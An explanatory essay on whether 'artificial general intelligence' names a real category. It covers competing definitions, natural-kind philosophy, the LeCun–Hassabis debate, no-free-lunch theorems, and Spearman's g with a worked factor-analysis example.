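# Is general AI a real category, or does it depend on what one believes about minds and machines?

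## What it would mean for general AI to be a real category

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with general intelligence, as opposed to one that can only play chess or read X-rays. Several companies are trying to build it, some government policies mention it, and researchers argue about whether it already exists. Much of that argument is not about what machines can do. Two well-informed people can agree on every task a system completes and every task it fails, and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The question is whether one of them is wrong about a fact or they are only using the term differently.

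In 2023 researchers at Microsoft announced that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that people mostly agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. A similar dispute arose in September 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Aguilera Briones tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those that rank systems by level, compare their whole profile of abilities with a person's, or measure how efficiently they learn new skills did not. Economic definitions left the question open because there was too little evidence about how much human labour the systems replace.

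One person did all that scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence today. A much stronger system might satisfy all five families of definitions, and the choice between them would then matter less. For weaker systems, the verdict depends on both the system and the definition.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on the future of technology and its risks. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reprints his examples, which include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems need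 not be conscious.

The phrase came into wide use by another route. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he emailed friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. He preferred the new phrase to "strong AI", partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used that term for the thesis that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He also liked the echo of the g factor, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different mental tests. He had doubts about the word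 "general", because he thought that some systems are more general than others but "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term "artificial general intelligence" appealed to some researchers around the time of the chess computer Deep Blue because they felt their colleagues had settled for single tasks and lost sight of the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, took the term as a pejorative for everyone else's research, some of which later contributed to machine intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that the term refers to anything real. She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. For example, the flexibility that makes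 young children quick learners also makes them poor long-term planners.

So the term had two meanings almost from the start. Gubrud cared about machines replacing human minds at work, and Goertzel's circle cared about breadth of ability. A machine with that breadth would probably replace human minds at work too, but a large enough collection of specialised machines could take over most jobs without any one of them being general.

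### The definitions in circulation

Since then, people have proposed many more definitions of general AI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of AGI and human-level AI by nine choices their proposers make.

People who define general AI disagree about whether economic value should count. OpenAI's Charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris wants to include tasks that people value for other reasons. Morris's team leaves out physical tasks, whereas a test credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Definitions also differ on whether a machine must work as a human mind does or only get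 the results, whether intelligence belongs to individuals or can belong to a firm or to humanity as a whole, and whether it means only reaching given goals or also judging which goals are worth pursuing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom even discusses human-level AI without requiring it to be general. The remaining choices are whether a definition has to be measurable, which tasks go into the test, and whether to look for an equivalent of the g factor in machines.

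The choice of tasks can by itself decide whether a system counts as general AI. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while acknowledging that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this implies arithmetic and facts are among the less important parts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts arithmetical and logical reasoning as necessary, so the two sides can disagree about AGI without disputing any test results.

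Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart conclude that defining AGI is a political and social matter because "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. That seems right about the choice among definitions, but it leaves open whether any of them refers to something real. Values influence what people call healthy, for example, but tuberculosis is still a disease with a cause that scientists discovered.

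An appendix to the 2025 position paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues lists nineteen accounts of AGI and related ideas such as strong AI and superintelligence, including a few from critics of the whole notion. Some of these accounts contradict each other. For example, Gubrud's definition doesn't require machines to be conscious, while Andrew Smart wrote in 2015 that a strong AI would have to be. Using a shared word hides these disagreements and creates what the paper calls an "illusion of consensus".

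### Gold, species, money and cheap shoes

Philosophers have long asked what makes a category real, and their stock example of a real one is gold. Every gold atom has 79 protons in its nucleus. That structure accounts for the metal's colour and softness, and a chemist who identifies a new nugget as gold can predict that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and resist most acids, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains. Gold is a natural kind, which means a grouping that exists whether or not anyone recognises it and that supports reliable predictions about new members. "Footwear under $100", by contrast, reflects what someone is willing to spend. Some groupings don't reflect even a practical purpose, such as the set containing Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*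 (2008).

Being artificial does not disqualify AGI from being a real category. Vitamin C from a factory is the same substance as vitamin C from an orange. The grouping has to be natural, but its members can be manufactured. Philosophers do argue about kinds that have only manufactured members, such as bismuth germanate, a synthetic compound used in particle detectors. If human beings have general intelligence and a machine could have the same thing, AGI is like factory-made vitamin C. If whatever machines have is something else, AGI is more like bismuth germanate.

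Jade is a warning. It looks like one mineral, and jewellers treat it as one, but two distinct minerals go by the name.

Biological species fit the model of gold badly, since members vary and hybrids exist. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a species is a property-cluster kind, a kind whose typical properties occur together because of a shared mechanism. For example, when an animal's colouring hides it from predators, predators find oddly coloured individuals sooner, so the odd colour rarely spreads. Odd individuals still appear, so no single property is necessary for membership, but a zoologist who has studied a hundred members can predict a good deal about the next one.

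Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, applies Boyd's idea to general intelligence in people and potentially in machines. In a person, reasoning, memory and perception occur together, and brain development, memory consolidation and deliberate control of attention help to keep them together under strain. Reynolds would therefore not call a machine generally intelligent merely because it showed every ability on the list on the day of the test. For example, if it scored 70 per cent on reasoning and then 30 per cent on similar problems in a new session a day later, the first score would have measured something temporary. These figures are illustrative, and Reynolds reports no experiment, but experimenters could test the idea.

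The philosopher Carl Craver objects that cluster kinds still depend partly on convention, because people partly decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same kind. A brain and a trained neural network might each have a mechanism that holds its abilities together, and whether the two mechanisms count as the same could depend on how finely one describes them. Matthew Slater, another philosopher of science, would drop the demand for a mechanism and ask only whether the cluster is stable enough to support predictions and explanations.

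Money shows that a category can be made by people and still be real. Searle holds that a piece of paper is money because people collectively accept it as money. Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, thinks acceptance is not enough and describes money as a bundle of causal powers that institutions sustain. On either account, a shopper who insists that a valid banknote is worthless is mistaken, even though examining the paper and ink would not reveal the mistake.

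From these examples one can draw four questions to ask about any proposed category:

1. Do the properties occur together?
2. Does a shared cause explain why they do?
3. Does membership predict anything new, beyond the properties that people used to sort the members?
4. Who drew the boundary?

| | Occur together? | Shared cause? | Predicts anything new? | Who drew the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
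| Gold | In every sample | Atomic structure | How an untested sample will react | Nobody: no atom has between 79 and 80 protons |
| A species | Mostly | Descent, interbreeding, habitat | A good deal, with exceptions | Nobody in the clear cases, biologists in the borderline ones |
| Money | While the institutions last | Laws, banks, habits of acceptance | What people will hand over for it | Governments, banks and users |
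| Footwear under $100 | Hardly, apart from the price | None | Very little | The shopper |

Prediction is probably the most useful of the four tests, but passing it would not settle whether general AI is a real category. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, argues that a category's usefulness for prediction is compatible with conventionalism, the view that kinds depend on the people who classify. More than one set of categories can also be useful. Biologists sort organisms by ancestry, but also by what they eat, grouping certain fungi, worms and bacteria together because they all live on decaying matter. Both schemes support predictions. Similarly, breadth of performance and efficiency of learning could both be real features of machines, without anything about the machines settling which one should be called "general intelligence".

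### Vague boundaries

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. General AI could still arrive without a sharp starting point, just as men go bald although no particular number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else. "Adult" is a closer parallel, because people need a line there. Bodies and judgement mature gradually over years, but legislators pick a birthday, often the eighteenth, because courts and election officials have to know whom to admit. People would still mature gradually if legislators had picked the seventeenth or the twenty-first.

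The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a stricter criterion that philosophers have suggested for natural kinds, which is that there must be no smooth transition from one kind to the next. Chemical elements meet it, since a chlorine nucleus has 17 protons, an argon nucleus has 18, and no nucleus can have a number in between. Anyone who uses this criterion to argue that AGI isn't a real category will have trouble counting biological species as real categories.

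Vagueness is only part of the difficulty with AGI, and maybe not the larger part. Two people who cannot decide whether a man is bald are both looking at his hair, but someone who defines AGI by economic output is looking at something different from someone who defines it by efficiency of learning. Aguilera Briones writes that three prominent definitions are "three quantities" rather than estimates of one. A compromise about where to put the threshold would not reconcile them.

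The competing definitions of AGI might be reconciled if breadth, quick learning and economic usefulness turned out to rise and fall together in machines, and for one reason. It would then hardly matter which of them a definition mentioned. If they vary independently, "AGI" is a name like "jade", which refers to two different minerals.

### Three jobs a definition can do

A stipulative definition is a decision about how a word will be used, so it can be useful or useless but not true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can refute the statement that raimexes are rational or learn anything about the world from it. A stipulation normally binds only those who choose to accept it. When it is backed by power or agreement, as with an age of majority or a term in a contract, it becomes a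 definition by fiat and binds other people too.

Other definitions report how people already use a word. A counterexample can show that such a definition is wrong. For example, a definition of "AGI" that includes pocket calculators fails as a report of usage, though it may be useful for other purposes. A report also has to reflect the variation in usage, and people use "AGI" in at least nineteen ways.

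The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure between deciding and reporting, which he called explication. It replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that keeps the uses that matter. Temperature, for instance, replaces the vague notion of warmth. Mathematicians do the same when they define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Nobody meant that by "pair", but under the definition two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match, which is all mathematicians need from the notion.

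Carnap judged a replacement concept by four standards: it should resemble the old concept, be exact, be fruitful (useful for stating many general laws or theorems) and be as simple as the other three allow. The computer scientist Pei Wang applies similar standards to intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He concedes in *A General Theory of Intelligence Topics* that the standards conflict, since an exact and simple definition often departs from the word's ordinary meaning. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, replies that Wang has given a theory of intelligence rather than a definition, and proposes to define AI as "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out.

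Explication looks like the most promising way to treat AGI. Aguilera Briones recommends something close to it, which is to ask what purpose a concept of AGI would have to serve and then which candidates serve it. People can choose the replacement, but their choice doesn't make it fruitful, because a definition that nobody can use to predict anything is useless even if many laboratories adopt it.

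This partly answers the question about the two people who agree on everything a system does. They may have stipulated different definitions, in which case they don't disagree about any fact. They may want the concept for different purposes, such as writing a law or planning research, in which case they disagree about what is worth tracking. Or they may agree about everything the system has done so far but predict different results on the next unfamiliar task, which is a factual disagreement that someone can test.

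### Views of the mind

They could also disagree about whether the system has a mind. Gubrud's definition does not depend on this, but some of the others do, and under those, whether the system counts as general AI will vary with one's view of what minds are.

Behaviourism is the view that to have a mind or intelligence is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. If a behaviourist and a colleague agree about everything a machine does and would do, the behaviourist will say that no question about its mind remains.

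Functionalism defines mental states by their causal roles. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing and avoidance, so anything with the right internal organisation can be in pain, whether it runs on neurons or chips. Two machines that behave identically could still differ mentally if they worked differently inside. Things grouped by function can be made of different materials, as knives can be made of stone, glass or steel, and philosophers disagree about whether such a varied group can be a natural kind.

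Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or determined by the physical. It is a claim about what exists and does not imply any particular theory of how thinking works.

Computationalism is a view about minds and machines, namely that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program could think. According to Rapaport, AI research works on the assumption that all cognition is computable, but he leaves open whether this is true.

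Physicalism does not entail computationalism, though people often conflate the two. The brain might be wholly physical and still work in ways no program can reproduce. Or a program might reproduce the brain's outputs without thinking, just as simulating a storm does not make the computer wet. Rapaport distinguishes being computable from working by computation. A process is computable if some algorithm gives the same outputs for the same inputs, even if the process itself does not work by computation. Computable behaviour would be enough for AGI if it is defined by results, but may not be if the definition requires a mind.

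Dualism, the view that minds or some of their properties are not physical, does not by itself rule out thinking machines. Dualists believe that something non-physical accompanies a human brain, so they need a further reason to deny that something similar could accompany a computer. They might believe, for example, that God gives souls only to human beings, or that only living tissue can support experience. Dualists who lack such a reason can leave the matter open. They can also accept AGI in Gubrud's sense, because his definition does not require machines to have minds.

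## Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis on whether people are generally intelligent

Behaviourists, functionalists and dualists can all assume that people, at least, are generally intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual picture, in which humans are the textbook example. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his research post at Meta, denied that humans are generally intelligent. The Decoder, in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, quotes him as saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

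LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about whether human intelligence can be called "general," not about whether the language models of the day would lead to human-level intelligence. A month later, at Davos, both men said that those models would not, Fortune (2026) reported.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People use "general intelligence" to mean the intelligence that humans have.
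2. A general intelligence could master tasks of every kind.
3. Humans can master only a narrow range of tasks, and they feel general because they cannot imagine the rest.
4. So human intelligence is not general, and the phrase misdescribes the one thing it is supposed to name.

He does not state the second premise outright, but the conclusion needs it.

LeCun's favourite example is chess. Choosing a good move means exploring a huge tree of possible continuations, and human memory is too small for that, so people are bad at chess and computers are good at it. But being weaker than machines at one task doesn't make people narrow, just as a decathlete who usually loses to the specialist in each event is still the broader athlete.

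LeCun made a more mathematical argument in an earlier interview, which the AI Podcast published as *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, a single glance is a string of a million bits, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible glances, a number with 301,030 digits. Learning to recognise a pattern means learning which glances should get the answer "yes" and which "no". Each glance can get either answer, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such yes-or-no functions. LeCun gives the number as 2^1,000,000, which is actually the number of possible glances. He says the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions.

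The corrected figure makes the fraction of functions a brain can represent even smaller. A brain that stores B bits can be in at most 2^B states, so it can represent at most 2^B functions. LeCun gives no value for B, but even a very generous one, such as 10^20, is negligible compared with 2^1,000,000.

But the same is true of every computer. Even a memory that stored one bit on each atom in the observable universe would hold a negligible share of the functions, so the count does not show that humans are more specialised than anything else. Nearly all of the functions are also patternless, meaning that the shortest way to specify one is to list its answer for every input. LeCun compares what people miss to heat. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignore the position and momentum of each molecule. He adds that the motion of those molecules may have strong structure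 that people are not wired to perceive. If so, humans are missing something worth knowing, but counting functions cannot show how often that happens.

His other example, a thought experiment, is better. Someone cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene now arrive far apart, and neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. If he is right, the brain would fail at a task that is both useful and learnable. A computer could probably work out the original order, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness. But a person could write that program, so the example is clearer evidence against the generality of the visual cortex than against the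 generality of people with tools.

### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis's argument also has a few steps:

1. A system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
2. A Turing machine has such an architecture.
3. Human brains, and the large AI systems known as foundation models, are approximately Turing machines.
4. So both are general, although any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning.

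A Turing machine is the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. With suitable rules, it can carry out any algorithm. "Universal" intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned into a formula, is a more demanding idea. It means acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis argues that people can be general without being universal.

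The first premise is probably too weak a test of generality, because an ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a blog post, similarly argues that existing computers already have these capabilities, so they can't be what people pursuing AGI want. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to supply the program, and learning is largely the process of finding it.

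It is also mathematically impossible for a single learner to learn everything computable. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the digit it did not predict. This sequence is computable, because running a program and flipping its answer is a computation. The program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has, but a second program that generates the sequence gets every digit right. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes related results by the philosopher Gordon Belot, who proved for several kinds of learner that each has an "evil twin", which performs well only where the first does not.

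Hassabis could answer that he was talking about an architecture, not a single learner. Every computable sequence has some program that predicts it. A brain with unlimited memory could run that program, but so could a laptop with unlimited memory.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. They add that it would not matter much if brains were, since people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

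Hassabis has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on Turing machines. He points out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Magnus Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but Hassabis finds it amazing that humans invented the game. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but designing airliners is hard to fit into that range. One could reply that it draws on evolved abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning. In that case, the evolved range is so wide that it seems odd to call it "specialised".

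### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides accept the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s.

Two switches control a lamp by an unknown rule. Each switch can be up or down, so there are four settings. At each setting the lamp is either on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. (LeCun does the same calculation with a million bits instead of two.) A learner sees what the lamp does at three settings and has to guess what it does at the fourth.

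If the lamp was off all three times, two of the sixteen rules fit. Either the lamp is always off, or it comes on only at the fourth setting. Any guess about the fourth setting is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same is true of each of the eight patterns the learner might have seen, so every learner is right under exactly eight of the sixteen rules.

This holds even for silly learners. Suppose one learner predicts that the lamp will do whatever it did most often, and another predicts the opposite. The lamp does the same thing at three or four of the settings under ten of the rules, and is on at two settings and off at two under the other six.

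| | Right under the 10 lopsided rules | Right under the 6 balanced rules | Right under all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Contrarian | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The theorem extends this to larger problems. If all possible problems count equally, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* that for every situation in which a classifier does well, there is an inverted one in which it does badly, so no classifier beats random guessing on average.

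Counting all problems equally is a drastic assumption. In the example, it makes the lamp as likely to be on as off at the fourth setting whatever the learner has seen, so the learner has learned nothing from its three observations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert has not justified it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he never advocated the assumption and uses it only as a tool. He concludes that a learner performs well when it fits the problems it is given. He also warns that the uneven distribution of real problems does not by itself favour any particular learner. In a world of balanced rules, for example, the contrarian would predict better.

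A weaker result holds no matter how common each problem is. Every learner fails at some task at which another learner succeeds. So no machine or person can succeed at all conceivable tasks, though one might still succeed at most of the tasks the world actually contains.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems are also limited to fixed procedures that go from data to a conclusion with no other input. Many standard algorithms also require the user to supply assumptions suited to the problem, and everyday human reasoning may not be a fixed procedure. A person who knows that lamps usually need both switches up has information that the learner in the example lacks.

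Whether real tasks have enough in common for one learner to do well on most of them is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. Nearly all possible datasets resemble the coin tosses, but real ones are highly compressible. The researchers also gave image-recognition networks tables of data, such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the pictures had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained models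 with random weights were somewhat biased towards simplicity.

These experiments are good evidence that the same bias towards simplicity is useful in unrelated fields. They are weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people chose which data to collect and probably chose subjects where they expected to find patterns. LeCun could say this is the blind spot he was talking about.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint study a related setting, the search for the best option among many, and state exactly when all search methods perform equally well on average. All the problems must be equally likely, and the set must include every version of each problem that can be made by reshuffling which option gets which score. LeCun's scrambled optic nerve is a reshuffling of this kind. If every scrambled form of vision were as common as the ordinary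 form, the wiring of the visual cortex would give no advantage. Igel and Toussaint report that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

So a learner is general only over some task distribution, meaning the tasks used to judge it and the weight given to each. LeCun judges people over all possible functions, where every learner is bound to fail. Hassabis uses the tasks that civilisations have found to do, and people do well on these partly because people chose them. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice, but LeCun's is a poor guide to how the word "general" is ordinarily used, because nothing could be general by his standard.

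### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace AGI with a different goal. They first sort existing definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

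They then require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent (anything described as general must really be general) and assessable, meaning researchers can measure progress towards it. They find that all the popular definitions fail, including one from a group led by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and one from François Chollet, an AI researcher who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. They list OpenAI's wording twice, with a different fault each time.

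| Definition | Fault | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's group: match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Inconsistent | Covers only human abilities and leaves out physical tasks |
| Chollet: acquire skills efficiently over a scope of tasks | Inconsistent | Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
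| Morris's team: perform a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Infeasible | Finite resources cannot support direct performance on so much |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible | The range includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent; not assessable | Covers only some tasks; the tests would have to keep growing |

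All the verdicts of inconsistency depend on taking "general" to mean "covering everything", but people rarely use the word that way. We call a doctor a general practitioner even though she refers many patients to specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics, and answer that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. They argue that the belief in human generality has led people to aim at copying humans, which is too narrow a goal. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the field's ambition rather than consistency.

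Goldfeder and colleagues argue that generality is infeasible because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but Goldblum and colleagues argue that they share structure, so effort spent on one can help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but stress that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity, so that learning one worsens performance on another. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which they think would probably beat a machine that folds both proteins and laundry. They make an exception for a machine that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of itself. This exception makes the claim hard to refute, because a broad system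 that matched the specialists could count as a collection of specialists.

They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as the replacement. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Later in 2026, according to The Decoder, LeCun expressed a similar idea by borrowing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". This is close to what many people mean by general intelligence, so LeCun and Hassabis may admire much the same ability under different names.

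Without the word "utility" in the definition, an SAI would have to learn infinitely many useless tasks, and the proposal would be as infeasible as those it replaces. But Goldfeder and colleagues do not define utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and leave the choice to others, since they consider it largely separate from their argument. They are also inconsistent about whether tasks must be important, because their abstract requires an SAI to surpass people at anything *important* that people can do, whereas the formal definition covers any task.

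The measurement of learning speed also depends on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose that system A needs 2 days to learn a new language and 20 to learn a new laboratory technique, while system B needs 10 days and 5. If the two skills count equally, B learns faster, with an average of 7.5 days against 11. If languages count three times as much, A learns faster, with 6.5 days against 8.75. The same problem arises for any two systems with different strengths. Weighting skills by economic value gives something close to OpenAI's definition, but based on learning tasks rather than doing them. If the weights come from societal agreement, someone has to specify which society.

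Deciding what counts as "anything important" therefore requires the same kind of choice that the paper criticises in other definitions. SAI can still be a good goal, and it has the advantage of not treating human abilities as the limit. A system that learned every skill faster than its rivals would also rank first however the skills were weighted, so its rank wouldn't depend on anyone's view of which skills matter. In any other case, somebody has to decide what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had argued a year earlier that making AGI the field's guiding goal weakens researchers' ability to choose good goals. Much of that worry would apply to SAI too if researchers adopted it without settling what it should be useful for.

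### Gopnik's trade-offs and Vallor's phlogiston

LeCun thinks intelligence is real but "general" is the wrong adjective for it. Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she extends her point about conflicting abilities to the whole of human life. She writes that children explore, adults use what they know to gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on culture. Each period requires its own kind of thinking, with motivations and computational abilities that conflict with those of the other two.

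No policy is best at both exploring and exploiting. A diner who keeps trying new restaurants, for example, gives up meals at the best one found so far, but would never find a better one by always returning there.

The best reply is that trade-offs rule out being best at everything at once, but generality requires much less than that. A mind could be fairly good at both exploring and exploiting, and good at judging when to switch. Gopnik herself says that people pass through all three periods, and that the whole set of capacities makes humans highly adaptable. A company could also run one copy of an AI system to explore and another to exploit, and let them share what they learn. Gopnik might answer that the family or the pair of machines is then general, but no single mind in it is. That would be a substantial concession, since some definitions already allow intelligence to belong to groups.

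Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the concept of general intelligence is obsolete. In an October 2025 post that 4gravitons quotes, she compares it to phlogiston and the aether. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released phlogiston. They gave up the idea after Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as a combination with oxygen, which also explained why metals gain weight when they burn. Vallor says that general intelligence likewise refers to nothing real, and that a richer scientific framework explains anything it once explained. In the abstract of a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges scientists to help delegitimise the concept in research and policy. She wants people to ask which capabilities people and the planet need but lack, instead of when AGI will arrive.

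Someone who abandons general intelligence still has to explain how one person can learn chess, plumbing and a second language, just as chemists who abandoned phlogiston still had to explain fire. Vallor would explain it by a set of distinct capabilities, and she may be right. But to show this, she would need to use those capabilities to predict how people and machines do on new tasks at least as well as she could with a single general ability. Lavoisier's theory replaced phlogiston because it explained the measurements better, and an analogy with it is no substitute for measurements.

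4gravitons replies differently, granting much of Vallor's point about science. A word processor is not a scientific kind either. It combines many capabilities, but people know what the term means and can see how the product changed office work. Similarly, AGI could be a machine that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. On this view, the category is real in the way that a type of product is, and buyers and sellers draw its boundary.

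The post also contains a bolder claim, that a fair number of intellectual tasks seem to "come bundled together". If they do, and for a common reason, general intelligence is more than a product category. The post gives no evidence for the bundling, though for humans the obvious evidence to check is a century of test scores.

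## The general factor in human and machine test scores

People who do well at one kind of intellectual task also seem to do well at others. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably be better than average at arithmetic, completing visual patterns and repeating a list of digits backwards. Psychologists have found correlations like these in nearly every set of mental tests they have tried. These correlations are the best empirical evidence that general intelligence is a natural kind, because they suggest that one thing inside people might explain their performance on very different tasks.

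The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a boys' preparatory school, he compared how 33 pupils ranked in four subjects, after allowing for age, with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell two tones apart. (For music and pitch he used only the 22 boys who took music lessons.) A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that neither is any help in predicting the other by a straight line. All the correlations he found were positive:

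| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Musical ability correlated more strongly with performance in Classics than with the ability to hear small differences in pitch. Spearman concluded that every score reflects one general ability, later known as g, plus an ability specific to the test.

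### How factor analysis finds g

Factor analysis is the method that grew out of this idea. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Put all the scores on a common scale, so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread) of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Assume that each score is g multiplied by a number, the test's loading, plus a remainder that has nothing to do with g or with the other tests. The correlation between two tests must then equal the product of their loadings.
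4. Find loadings that reproduce the correlations. Classics correlates with French at 0.83 and with English at 0.78, and French correlates with English at 0.67. So the square of the Classics loading is 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.97, which makes the loading 0.98. French then gets 0.84 and English 0.79.
5. Check the assumption against correlations not yet used. Music correlates with Classics at 0.63, which gives music a loading of 0.64. Music should therefore correlate with English at 0.64 × 0.79 = 0.51, and it does.
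6. Square each loading to get the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, and average the shares.

The same calculation predicts the other eight unused correlations in the table to within 0.09. The largest error is for French and pitch, where it predicts 0.57 and the actual correlation is 0.65. When a modern program fits all fifteen correlations at once, g accounts for about 63 per cent of the variance.

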